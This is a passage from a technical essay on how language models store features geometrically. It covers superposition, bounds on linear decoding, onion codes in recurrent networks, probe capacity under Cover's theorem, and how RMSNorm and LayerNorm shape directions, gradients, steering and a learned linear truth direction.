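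If a later layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, the noise has to reach four standard deviations to cause a false alarm. That happens about 3 times in 100,000. But a model with a million features would still have about 32 false alarms at any moment, alongside 64 features that are actually active. Reducing the number of false alarms to one would take about 5,800 dimensions.

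### Superposition

Storing more features than there are dimensions is known as superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks for which they knew the true features. Each network had to compress a list x of m features into d dimensions, with d smaller than m, and then recover the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on some features than on others.

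One set-up had 20 features and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however rarely the features were active. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, with more of them zero at any one time, it stored more than five. At first it arranged the extra features in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At higher sparsity it used more complicated shapes.

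Sparsity lets two features share one dimension with little error. If the dimension stores h = x₁ − x₂, then ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂ exactly, unless both features are active. If each is active 5 per cent of the time, both are active in 0.25 per cent of cases, and the average squared error is about 0.0008. Using the dimension for only one feature and guessing the average for the other gives an error of about 0.016, 19 times as large.

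The very large numbers in the table of directions depend on the number of active features staying fixed as the total grows. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also adds interference, and the number that fit grows only in proportion to d. Ignoring constants, their bound allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active 1 per cent of the time, and about 145 at 0.1 per cent.

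The networks also often gave perpendicular directions to features that tended to occur together, and allowed overlaps between features that rarely did. This could be a reason for subspaces to be local. The features active in one kind of text would have perpendicular directions, and different features active in another kind of text could use directions that overlap with those. However, the experiment cannot explain why features have directions at all, because the formula h = Wx gives each feature one.

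### The price of reading features linearly

A network has to store its features and also keep inactive ones from appearing active. In *alternative models of superposition*, a commenter objects to a toy model whose loss counted only the active features. That loss did not penalise inactive features that wrongly appeared active, which made the model's task much easier than a real network's.

Garg and colleagues treat storing features and reading them as separate requirements. Let z be a list of m feature values between −1 and 1, with at most k of them nonzero. Feature i has a direction aᵢ for storing it and a direction bᵢ for reading it. If the aᵢ are the columns of a matrix A and the bᵢ are the columns of a matrix B, the activation is Az and the readings are BᵀAz. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to keep every reading within ε of the true value for every possible z. The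 table compares their results with a classical one for non-linear decoding, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

| Type of decoding | Dimensions | For k = 64 and m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, enough | k log(m/k) | 620 |
| Linear, needed | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 9,500 |
| Linear, enough | k² log m | 57,000 |

The non-linear decoder finds the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. One layer of a network cannot generally solve this optimisation problem.

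Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough for linear decoding. They use the same directions for storing and reading features, and choose them so that the cosine between any two is below ε/k. Then k overlaps add up to at most ε. The number of dimensions needed to keep every cosine below μ grows like 1/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives the factor k².

The proof that nearly as many dimensions are needed starts from the matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. A theorem by Alon implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have some large off-diagonal entries. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. It follows by a counting argument that some feature interferes with at least 2k others. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so if those k features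 are active together, the error exceeds ε.

The figures in the last column show only how the requirements grow. For these values of k and m, the lower bound applies only to errors larger than 1, which would make the readings useless. The constants are also large, so with ε = 0.5 the construction from random vectors needs about 900,000 dimensions, only slightly fewer than the million that exactly perpendicular directions would need.

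These requirements are so high because they cover the worst possible combination of features. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 64 that overlap most with a given feature have an average cosine of about 0.063 with it. If those 64 were active together, they would produce a false reading of about 4, compared with typical noise of 0.125 from a random set of 64. For random sets, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k, as in the estimate of 5,800, rather than k². Real text falls between these two cases, because related features tend to occur together but nothing selects the most harmful combination.

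Linear decoding cannot need fewer dimensions than decoding in general, because it is a special case. A shortage of dimensions therefore cannot explain why a network would make its features linearly readable, though it can explain why features that already have fixed directions end up nearly perpendicular. The more likely reason for linear readability is that the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues note that a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, while a non-linear code would take several layers to unpack. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each readout does not help much, as Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound on the number of dimensions still grows in the same way.

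Linear reading can work even when the storage directions are far from perpendicular. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Reading "cat" with (1, −1) and "happy" with (0, 1) recovers both exactly. In high dimensions, Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all the storage directions are nearly parallel because they share one large component. The storage directions must be nearly perpendicular only if all the storage and reading vectors have length close to 1. Near-perpendicularity in a trained model therefore also depends on whatever keeps those vectors short.

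### Are curved codes more fragile?

An informal argument for linear features starts from the interference between them. When many features are active at once, every reading contains some error from the others. A linear readout multiplies this error by a constant, whereas the effect on a non-linear readout depends on the values of the other features. If a readout squares its input and the noise is 0.125, the error is 0.27 for an input of 1 and 0.77 for an input of 3. The errors also no longer average to zero, because squaring makes the noise positive on average.

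The argument works well against codes that pack information very tightly. Elhage and colleagues give an example that stores two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 in a single number

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and Z is a whole number. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, t is 0.382. The first decimal gives x to the nearest tenth below, and the remaining digits give y. But if interference adds just 0.02, t becomes 0.402, and the decoder reads y as 0.02 instead of 0.82. Without noise, a version of this code with steep slopes instead of jumps had a lower error than storing either number alone or their average.

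The argument fails for gently curved features. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a line from −1 to 1, neighbours are 0.33 apart, and noise of 0.125 in each dimension moves a day in the middle closer to a neighbour's position than to its own about 18 per cent of the time. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the same noise does this about 0.05 per cent of the time. The circle uses a second dimension, but its activations all have length 1, the same as the longest ones on the line. A non-linear readout can also remove interference, as the ReLU does for a pair of opposite features.

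Fragility therefore depends on how sharply the readout responds to small changes, and the readout of a curved code can respond gradually. The argument better explains why separate features add together. If each feature has its own subspace and they are simply added, the error in reading one feature does not depend on a complicated interaction between the others. Each feature can still be a circle within its subspace, as the generalised hypothesis allows. The case for simple sums may be strongest for combinations that never occurred in training. A network can adjust curved boundaries to fit combinations it has memorised, but it has no examples to guide that adjustment for new ones.

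A proof would have to fix the number of dimensions, the maximum activation length, the noise distribution and the decoder type, and then show that no curved code has a lower error than the linear one. Showing that gradient descent finds the linear code would be a further step. Garg and colleagues leave open the related question of when a linear readout can recover features that a network has stored non-linearly.

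### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Some networks do learn a code in which features lack separate directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) studied gated recurrent networks, which store their memory in a single vector. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. Networks of all sizes learned the task. The smallest repeated 95 per cent of sequences exactly, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them exactly.

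The smallest networks marked a token's position by its size. In a simplified version, the memory for the sequence "c, a, b" is

h = c + 0.1a + 0.01b,

where each letter stands for that token's vector. The output layer recognises c because it is by far the largest part. The network then receives c as its next input and removes it from the memory, which leaves a as the largest part. A token has the same direction in every position, so no subspace belongs to the second position alone. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

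To find out which code each network used, they edited the memory and checked whether the network then repeated the intended sequence. The first test looked for a separate linear subspace for each position, and the second for a separate subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third replaced a token by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled according to the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

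| Dimensions of the memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

Scaled edits worked at every network size, including in networks with linear subspaces, so their success alone does not show which code a network uses. The failure of the linear edits in small networks is more informative, but those edits were designed for exactly perpendicular subspaces and would have missed an overlapping linear code. Probes on the 64-dimensional networks help to rule out such a code. Neither a linear probe nor an MLP could decode the whole sequence at once, while probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

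Csordás and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of space. A linear code for thirty tokens in nine positions would need 270 distinguishable directions, whereas the onion code needs only 30. This is consistent with their finding that edits to one position at a time worked reliably only in networks with at least 512 dimensions. But networks with only 64 dimensions did use linear subspaces when the researchers trained them without feeding each output back in as the next input. So the small networks had enough room for a linear code, and used the onion code only when the feedback gave them a way to decode it.

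This is consistent with the idea that a code's linearity depends on the decoder as well as the available space. An onion code is less useful to a transformer, because attention layers can look up earlier tokens directly and a layer may need any stored feature at any time, rather than in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that similar codes could still appear in transformers, which also have to fit many features into a limited residual stream.

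### Linear structure that needs no training

High dimensions also make some kinds of linear structure so common that finding them in a model is weak evidence that training produced them. One analysis of Gemma-2B reported that the vector for "animal" was perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", and that other hierarchies of concepts showed the same pattern. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same right angles. They also found them between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions, and in an untrained unembedding matrix.

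Much of the effect comes from whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. Any invented hierarchy then follows the rule. For example, if a category contains three tokens with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and is represented by their average, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), then the first token minus this average is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), which is perpendicular to the average whatever the tokens mean.

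Gemma-2B has many more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately there. But Golechha and colleagues argue that random vectors in so many dimensions are close to perpendicular anyway. The measured cosines would therefore count as evidence only if they were clearly smaller than the 1/√d expected by chance.

The original result may still be partly real despite their criticism. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that, for both real and nonsense categories, the words in a subcategory also help determine the broader category's vector. This overlap can produce right angles by itself. The original researchers had tried to reduce the overlap by drawing a separate sample of words for each category. The right angles then remained in the real unembedding but disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors, which suggests that meaning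 contributes to them.

Linear probes have a similar problem. Given p points in N dimensions, there are 2ᵖ ways to divide them into two classes. Cover worked out in 1965 how many of these divisions a flat boundary through the origin can make. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one point at a time. If a boundary for the existing points can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so one division becomes two. Otherwise the new point's side is already fixed. A boundary forced through a given point has one dimension less to vary in, so the number of divisions C satisfies

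C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

which leads to

C(p, N) = 2 [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

This requires every set of N or fewer points to be linearly independent. When p is at most N, the formula gives 2ᵖ, so every division is possible. When p = 2N, exactly half of the divisions are possible.

A probe with an offset has one extra number to adjust, so for activations with 4,096 dimensions N is 4,097. It can then separate any 4,097 such points perfectly, even if the labels are random. It can separate 98.5 per cent of random labellings of 8,000 points, 50 per cent for 8,194 points and 1.2 per cent for 8,400. Perfectly separating 2,000 French texts from 2,000 others is therefore no evidence of a French feature unless the probe also beats chance on new texts, which a probe trained on random labels would not do.

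Separation is more meaningful when the activations have few dimensions. If they fill a ten-dimensional patch, N is 11, and a probe can separate only half of the random labellings of 22 points. Perfectly separating thousands of points within such a patch would be strong evidence that the property is related to the patch's geometry.

A better test of linear features is to look for a property that high dimensions do not provide automatically. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes global linearity, with one fixed direction per feature. It proves that, under suitable conditions, SAEs should recover the most common of these directions first and keep them as the SAEs grow. SAEs trained on different datasets should also share the features that occur often in both.

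The tests used two large embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 directions. When SAEs trained on five different kinds of data were compared in pairs, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. For directions found by PCA, the share that matched was usually zero and never above 15 per cent.

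The stable features are better evidence for fixed directions than right angles are, because PCA on the same high-dimensional vectors found much less in common. But an SAE might repeatedly find the same few directions around a circle, so stability does not show that the underlying features lie along straight lines.

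## What normalisation does to directions and gradients

Normalisation favours storing information in an activation's direction rather than its length, because it removes the length before any attention or MLP layer reads the activation. High dimensions make some linear structure easy to form, but they don't favour direction over length. By rescaling activations, normalisation also changes the backpropagated gradients and the effect of adding a vector to the residual stream.

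### The derivative of RMSNorm

Without the learned gain γ and the tiny constant ε, RMSNorm is

N(x) = √d · x/|x|,

where |x| is the length of x. Every output lies on a sphere of radius √d. To find the derivative, split a small change δ into a part along x and a part perpendicular to x. The part along x alters only the length, and the division cancels it. The perpendicular part turns the vector, and the division scales it by √d/|x|. The Jacobian is therefore

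J = (√d/|x|) (I − xxᵀ/|x|²),

where I is the identity matrix and the bracket removes any component along x. For example, adding 0.1 to the first coordinate of (3, 4) changes the output by about (0.018, −0.014). The second output coordinate falls even though the second input coordinate stayed the same.

Normalisation removes a vector's overall length, so the next layer can respond only to its direction. It preserves the ratios between features, so the onion code c + 0.1a + 0.01b that small recurrent networks learned would pass through RMSNorm intact.

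A model can store information in direction without giving each feature one fixed direction. Normalisation preserves the shape of a circle centred at the origin, because all its points are the same distance from the origin, but it bends a straight line into an arc. Normalisation on its own therefore suits circles better than lines.

### Gradients that turn the activation

If the loss depends on the direction of the final activation h but not on its length, the gradient of the loss with respect to h has no component along h. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) proves this for any loss and any normalisation whose output does not depend on the length of its input. The loss at sh is the same for every s > 0, so its derivative with respect to s is zero. At s = 1 that derivative is ∇L·h, so ∇L is perpendicular to h.

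In earlier layers this is only partly true. The gradient that comes back through a layer's normalisation is perpendicular to that layer's input. The gradient that follows the residual connections all the way from the output skips those normalisations and is perpendicular only to the final activation. The total gradient at a middle layer can therefore have a component along that layer's activation.

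Without the final normalisation, making h longer can lower the loss. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that ∇L·h is at most −(1 − p)m when the correct token has probability p and its logit exceeds every other by at least m > 0. With p = 0.8 and m = 2, making h 1 per cent longer lowers the loss by about 0.004 or more. When they removed the final normalisation from small models trained on children's stories, the logits grew rapidly. An extra loss term that held the activations near a fixed length largely stopped the growth.

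Normalisation matters for the theory of Jiang and colleagues, in which context and token vectors grow as they turn towards each other. Take their loss exp(−u·v), where u is the context vector and v is the token vector, and replace u with û, the same vector scaled to length one. A gradient step still adds a multiple of û to v, but it now adds to u a multiple of the part of v perpendicular to u, which still turns u towards v. The two vectors therefore still align after normalisation, but only the token vector has to grow.

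The factor √d/|x| also means that longer activations receive smaller gradients. If two tokens' activations have the same direction but one is ten times as long, the longer one receives a gradient a tenth as large through the normalisation.

### When an added vector acts linearly

Now add a vector v that is perpendicular to x and t times as long. By Pythagoras, the sum has length |x|√(1 + t²), so

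N(x + v) = √d (x + v) / (|x|√(1 + t²)).

The numerator is linear in v, and the only nonlinearity is the shared factor 1/√(1 + t²). The table shows how this factor changes the rest of the activation and the added direction, in units of the sphere's radius.

| Length of v relative to x | Shrinkage of the rest | Component along v | Component if the effect were linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
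| 0.3 | 4.2% | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.89 | 2 |

For small t the factor is about 1 − t²/2, so halving the addition cuts the shrinkage to a quarter. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same correction for transformers that keep each activation's length constant from layer to layer. A small update moves the activation along the sphere's tangent, and a correction proportional to the square of the update's length pulls it back along x.

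The shrinkage depends on the angle between v and x as well as on their relative size. If v is a tenth as long as x but lies at 60 degrees to it, the rest shrinks by 5.1 per cent, ten times as much as at a right angle. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream is usually within about a degree of perpendicular, so adding one shrinks the rest by close to the right-angle amount. The model's own updates are not random, though. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream grows faster than it would if updates of the measured size were perpendicular to it, which suggests that many updates point partly along the existing activation.

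Normalisation can also turn one global direction into many local ones. Adding a small multiple of a vector v to an activation x moves the normalised output along the part of v perpendicular to x, so the direction depends on x. If v has a cosine of 0.5 with x, the output moves in a direction 30 degrees away from v. With a cosine of 0.016, the difference is about one degree. A feature that adds the same vector everywhere therefore moves the output in nearly the same direction only where the activation is almost perpendicular to that vector.

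Normalisation bends flat patches in a similar way, but a patch that lies far from the origin relative to its size stays almost flat. Suppose a patch's centre lies at distance 10s from the origin, and the patch extends a distance s from its centre, perpendicular to the line from the origin. After normalisation, its edge deviates from the tangent plane at its centre by 0.5 per cent of the sphere's radius.

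### Longer activations in later layers

The residual stream often gets longer with depth. In GPT-2 XL, its average length grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold. A perpendicular vector half as long as the activation at layer 5 would be about a tenth as long as the activation at layer 41, and the shrinkage it causes would fall from 11 to 0.5 per cent. As the stream grows, a vector of fixed length therefore acts more linearly but has less effect.

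In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of the attention and MLP layers grow at about the same rate as the residual stream for much of the network, so new updates stay about as large relative to it. The stream's growth therefore does not make the later layers themselves more linear. It mainly makes normalisation closer to linear for vectors that earlier layers wrote, or that a researcher adds without adjusting their length.

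One proposed reason for the growth is that a layer cannot easily erase what earlier layers wrote. To cancel a vector, the layer has to subtract the right amount, but normalisation removes the activation's length from its input. Writing new information at a larger scale is easier. This account is incomplete, because in some other models activations get shorter over part of the network, perhaps because their length is predictable enough for layers to cancel old information.

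Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, measured the lengths of activations in seven models on a million tokens of Wikipedia. In Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation of the length was about 26 per cent of the mean before the first normalisation in each block and 2 per cent after it. The longest activation had a length of 549, compared with an average of 12. An added vector would have almost no effect on an activation that long.

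### Mean subtraction and the learned gain

LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes the component of x along (1, 1, …, 1), so the outputs lie on a sphere with one fewer dimension before the gain is applied. This component is usually small. In six of the seven models, the average angle between an activation and the all-ones vector was between 88.7 and 90.0 degrees. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees, and the component made up about 4 per cent of the squared length.

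The gain γ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. This step is linear, so one can merge it into the next layer's weight matrix, but it can rotate individual vectors considerably. In Llama-3-8B, the average angle between an activation and its normalised version was 20 degrees before attention and 25 degrees before the MLP. Llama uses RMSNorm, and dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction, so the gain causes all of this rotation. The gradient stays perpendicular to the activation with or without a gain, because the input to the gain does not depend on the activation's length.

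LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so the entries sum to zero before the gain is applied. After the gain, the sum of yᵢ/γᵢ is therefore the same for every input, and the outputs never vary along the direction (1/γ₁, …, 1/γ_d). Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, found this direction in all nine LayerNorm models they tested with random weights, and in none of the five RMSNorm models. LayerNorm confines its outputs to a flat subspace by construction, but that subspace has only one dimension fewer than the full space, which has hundreds or thousands, so this constraint cannot explain patches with ten dimensions.

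### Folding data and setting confidence

Normalisation is non-linear, and a network can compute with it. For example, if we shift every point on a circle of radius 1 to the right by 2, we can then scale each one back to length 1. The leftmost point (−1, 0) shifts to (1, 0) and the rightmost point (1, 0) shifts to (3, 0), so after scaling both are at (1, 0). The top point (0, 1) ends up at (0.89, 0.45). If the horizontal axis represented temperature, very hot and very cold would now share a position, separate from mild.

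Stretching before normalising can turn a continuous quantity into something like a plus or minus sign. If we multiply the horizontal coordinate by 5 and then normalise, most points on the circle move close to its left or right end. A small network with normalisation as its only non-linearity can learn to separate two interleaved spirals by combining such steps.

Folding and near-linear addition follow from the same formula. After the shift by 2, the top point's horizontal coordinate is 11 per cent smaller than that of the two extremes. With a shift of 10, the difference is only 0.5 per cent, so the fold is barely noticeable unless a later layer amplifies it. Whether normalisation acts non-linearly therefore depends on how much the activations vary relative to the component they share.

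Language models seem to use this non-linearity to control their confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP layer write large vectors that raise or lower all logits about equally, which by itself barely changes the probabilities. But these vectors also make the activation longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it. If two tokens' logits differ by 2, the more likely token is 7.4 times as probable as the other. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the activation reduces this ratio to 4.1, even though the vector has no direct effect on the difference between the logits.

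Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in a version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident.

The non-linearity can matter even when the added vector is small. Researchers often estimate an attention head's direct effect on a logit by holding the final LayerNorm's scaling factor fixed. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the change in the logit when they removed the head's output and recalculated the factor. In GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49 per cent of the average effect.

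The table of additions shows how this can happen. Suppose a head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the activation and a tenth as long. It adds 0.5 to a logit, while the rest contributes 50. Removing the head lets the rest grow by 0.5 per cent, which adds 0.25 to the logit, half of what the head contributed. The error may be smaller for the probabilities than for a single logit, because a change shared by all logits doesn't affect the probabilities.

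### Angle and length in steering experiments

If direction carries the information, a probe should work as well on activations scaled to length one as on the originals. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. For each dataset, they trained separate linear probes on the original activations, the rescaled activations and the lengths alone. The probes on rescaled activations were almost as accurate as those on the originals, while those on lengths alone were near chance.

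The strength of this evidence depends on how much the lengths vary. The next table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of the mean length for five of the models, measured three quarters of the way through each model.

| Model | Last token of the prompt | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8 | 15.7 |
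| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7 | 21.1 |

When lengths vary by only 8 per cent, rescaling hardly changes the activations, so the two probes are bound to agree. Gemma is more informative because its lengths vary a great deal and still do not reveal the concepts. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that Gemma's lengths vary more because it also normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream, but they did not test this by changing the architecture. The result covers only a few concepts, so length may still carry other information, such as confidence.

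They then steered the models by replacing each activation x at that layer with

y = β|x| (cs + √(1 − c²) v),

where s is the concept's direction, v is the direction of the rest of x, c is the chosen cosine with s, and β scales the length. Both s and v have length one. At c = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the concept itself stayed within about 2.5 percentage points for all the values of β they tried.

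β changes the length of y but not the proportion between the concept and the rest, so after normalisation the next layer's input is the same. Length must therefore matter because later layers add their updates to y, and those updates are smaller relative to y when y is longer. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that a longer activation has more capacity for other information, but β leaves the proportion of other information unchanged.

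Steering at a fixed length also shrinks the rest of the activation. If x starts perpendicular to s, setting c to 0.7 leaves the rest at 71 per cent of its original size. Adding a multiple of s until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves the rest at full size and makes the activation 40 per cent longer. In the experiments, adding s in this way usually gave much lower perplexity than steering at a fixed length, and better scores on a test of general knowledge. This fits the idea that the rest of the activation has to keep its size relative to later updates. It may also explain why adding vectors works well even though the information lies mainly in direction.

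### Models without normalisation

If normalisation causes linear structure, a model trained without normalisation should have less of that structure. Researchers can now build such models, although most have done so for reasons other than testing this prediction.

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They worked through one normalisation layer at a time, replacing its standard deviation with a fixed average and then fine-tuning the model. On a filtered collection of text, the final loss was between 0.03 and 0.10 higher than for the best version with LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's activation also fell from about 3,600 to between 300 and 500, so it was no longer unusually long.

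They also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to predict the effect of swapping an activation between prompts. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make it more accurate. Swapping a whole activation is a large change, and other non-linear parts of the network seem to limit its accuracy more than normalisation does.

Kanavalau and colleagues instead gradually removed normalisation while training small models from scratch. The loss rose by 0.7 to 1.5 per cent when they kept the final normalisation, and by 0.8 to 1.8 per cent when they removed it too and used the extra loss term to hold the length near a target.

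In both cases, the models had normalisation for at least the early part of training. If their features turned out to be linear, that would show the linear structure can persist without normalisation, but not that it would have formed without it.

Training without normalisation from the start is a better test. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh,

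DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β,

where α is a single learned number and the tanh function acts on each coordinate separately. They trained LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, and the final losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses a different S-shaped function and reports better results than with either LayerNorm or Dynamic Tanh.

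Dynamic Tanh's output depends on the activation's length. If αx is 0.1 in some coordinate, doubling x raises the tanh output from 0.100 to 0.197, which nearly doubles the next layer's input. The gradient can also have a component along the activation. But Dynamic Tanh also limits extreme values and depends on the coordinate axes, so a difference in linear structure between models that use it and models that use normalisation could have more than one cause.

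None of these studies compares how linear features are with and without normalisation. *SCALAR* (2025) comes closest, since it analyses SAEs in small language models with Dynamic Tanh. However, it uses Dynamic Tanh because the Jacobian of an MLP block then takes little compute, not to study how normalisation affects features.

Word2vec learns parallel differences between words without normalisation, so normalisation is not necessary for all linear structure. It can even work against such structure, since parallel directions in the simplified model of Zhao and colleagues lasted to the end of training only without the rescaling. The case that normalisation causes linear structure rests more on a one-layer transformer that learns a direction for truth.

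## A one-layer model in which normalisation creates a linear feature

In many language models, a linear probe can separate activations for true statements from those for false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents a one-layer transformer that learns such a separation from scratch. Its activations become linearly separable only after normalisation, and the model is small enough to calculate by hand why this happens.

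### Why knowing what is true lowers the loss

Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). With probability ρ both attributes are correct, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Otherwise both are random, as in "France, Rome, Japan, Lima". A bit T records which case applies, but it is not part of the model's input.

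Information about T makes the second attribute easier to predict. Suppose ρ = 0.99, there are 512 attributes, and a model has memorised every fact but does not use the first pair. Its average loss is lowest when it assigns 99 per cent probability to the correct attribute and spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over the others. The loss is then about 0.01 on a true sequence and 10.8 on a false one. A model that also uses T can reduce these losses to 0 and 6.2, which lowers the average loss by 0.056.

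With many attributes, the saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ,

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99 and 0.01 bits at ρ = 0.999. The first pair is enough to work out T. A wrong attribute means the sequence is false, and a correct one means it is almost certainly true, because a random attribute is correct only once in 512 times.

This incentive exists in real text only if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It resembles an older idea that language models learn to imitate different kinds of writers, some more truthful than others, but it doesn't require more and less truthful writers to use different words.

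The evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened, certainly did not, or something in between. Of the 71,274 events marked as certain either way, 2.1 per cent were certainly false. If one event in an article was false, the chance that another was also false was about 4 per cent, roughly twice the overall rate. This correlation is far weaker than the perfect one in the artificial data. The labels also describe events rather than statements. "The talks did not take place" is a true sentence about an event that didn't happen, so the clustering may partly reflect articles that contain many denials.

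### How true pairs cancel

The simplest version of the model has one attention layer and no MLP. Each token has its own perpendicular input vector e and its own perpendicular output vector u, which the unembedding reads. Attention gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones. The model learns only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to the attention average.

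After training, W has a clear structure. If we set all its coefficients to 1 and leave out some terms that depend only on position, it does the following:

W e_x = u_g(x) − e_x

W e_y = e_g⁻¹(y) − u_y

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. A subject adds its correct attribute to the output, an attribute adds the subject it belongs to, and each subtracts itself.

For "France, Paris", the two contributions are (Paris − France) and (France − Paris), which add up to zero. For "France, Rome", they are (Paris − France) and (Italy − Rome). Their sum consists of four perpendicular vectors of length one, so its squared length is 4. In the trained model the coefficients differ, so the contributions for a true pair may not cancel completely, but Ravfogel and colleagues show that their sum is always shorter for a true pair than for a false one.

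This difference in length changes the model's confidence at the second subject. Suppose all coefficients are 3, which cancels the averaging over three tokens. After a true pair, the activation is the position vector plus the output vector for the correct answer, with a squared length of 2. After a false pair, it also includes the four leftover vectors, so its squared length is 6. Normalisation divides by the length, so the correct answer's logit is 1.7 times as large after a true pair as after a false one. With 20 facts and the 83 dimensions this model needs for them, the correct answer gets a probability of 94 per cent after a true pair and 34 per cent after a false one.

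The model is still far from ideal on false sequences, where it should assign each attribute 5 per cent because all are equally likely. One of the leftover vectors is the output vector for the first subject's correct attribute, so after "France, Rome, Japan" the model assigns "Paris" the same 34 per cent as "Tokyo". Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie holds for any positive coefficients, and also observed it in the trained model.

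*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes final-layer neurons that control confidence in large language models. The leftover input vectors for France and Italy have the same role here. The unembedding maps them to zero, but they make the activation longer.

### From length to a direction

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear readout at the attribute token can separate true pairs from false ones, whatever values W takes, so a difference in length alone is not a linear feature.

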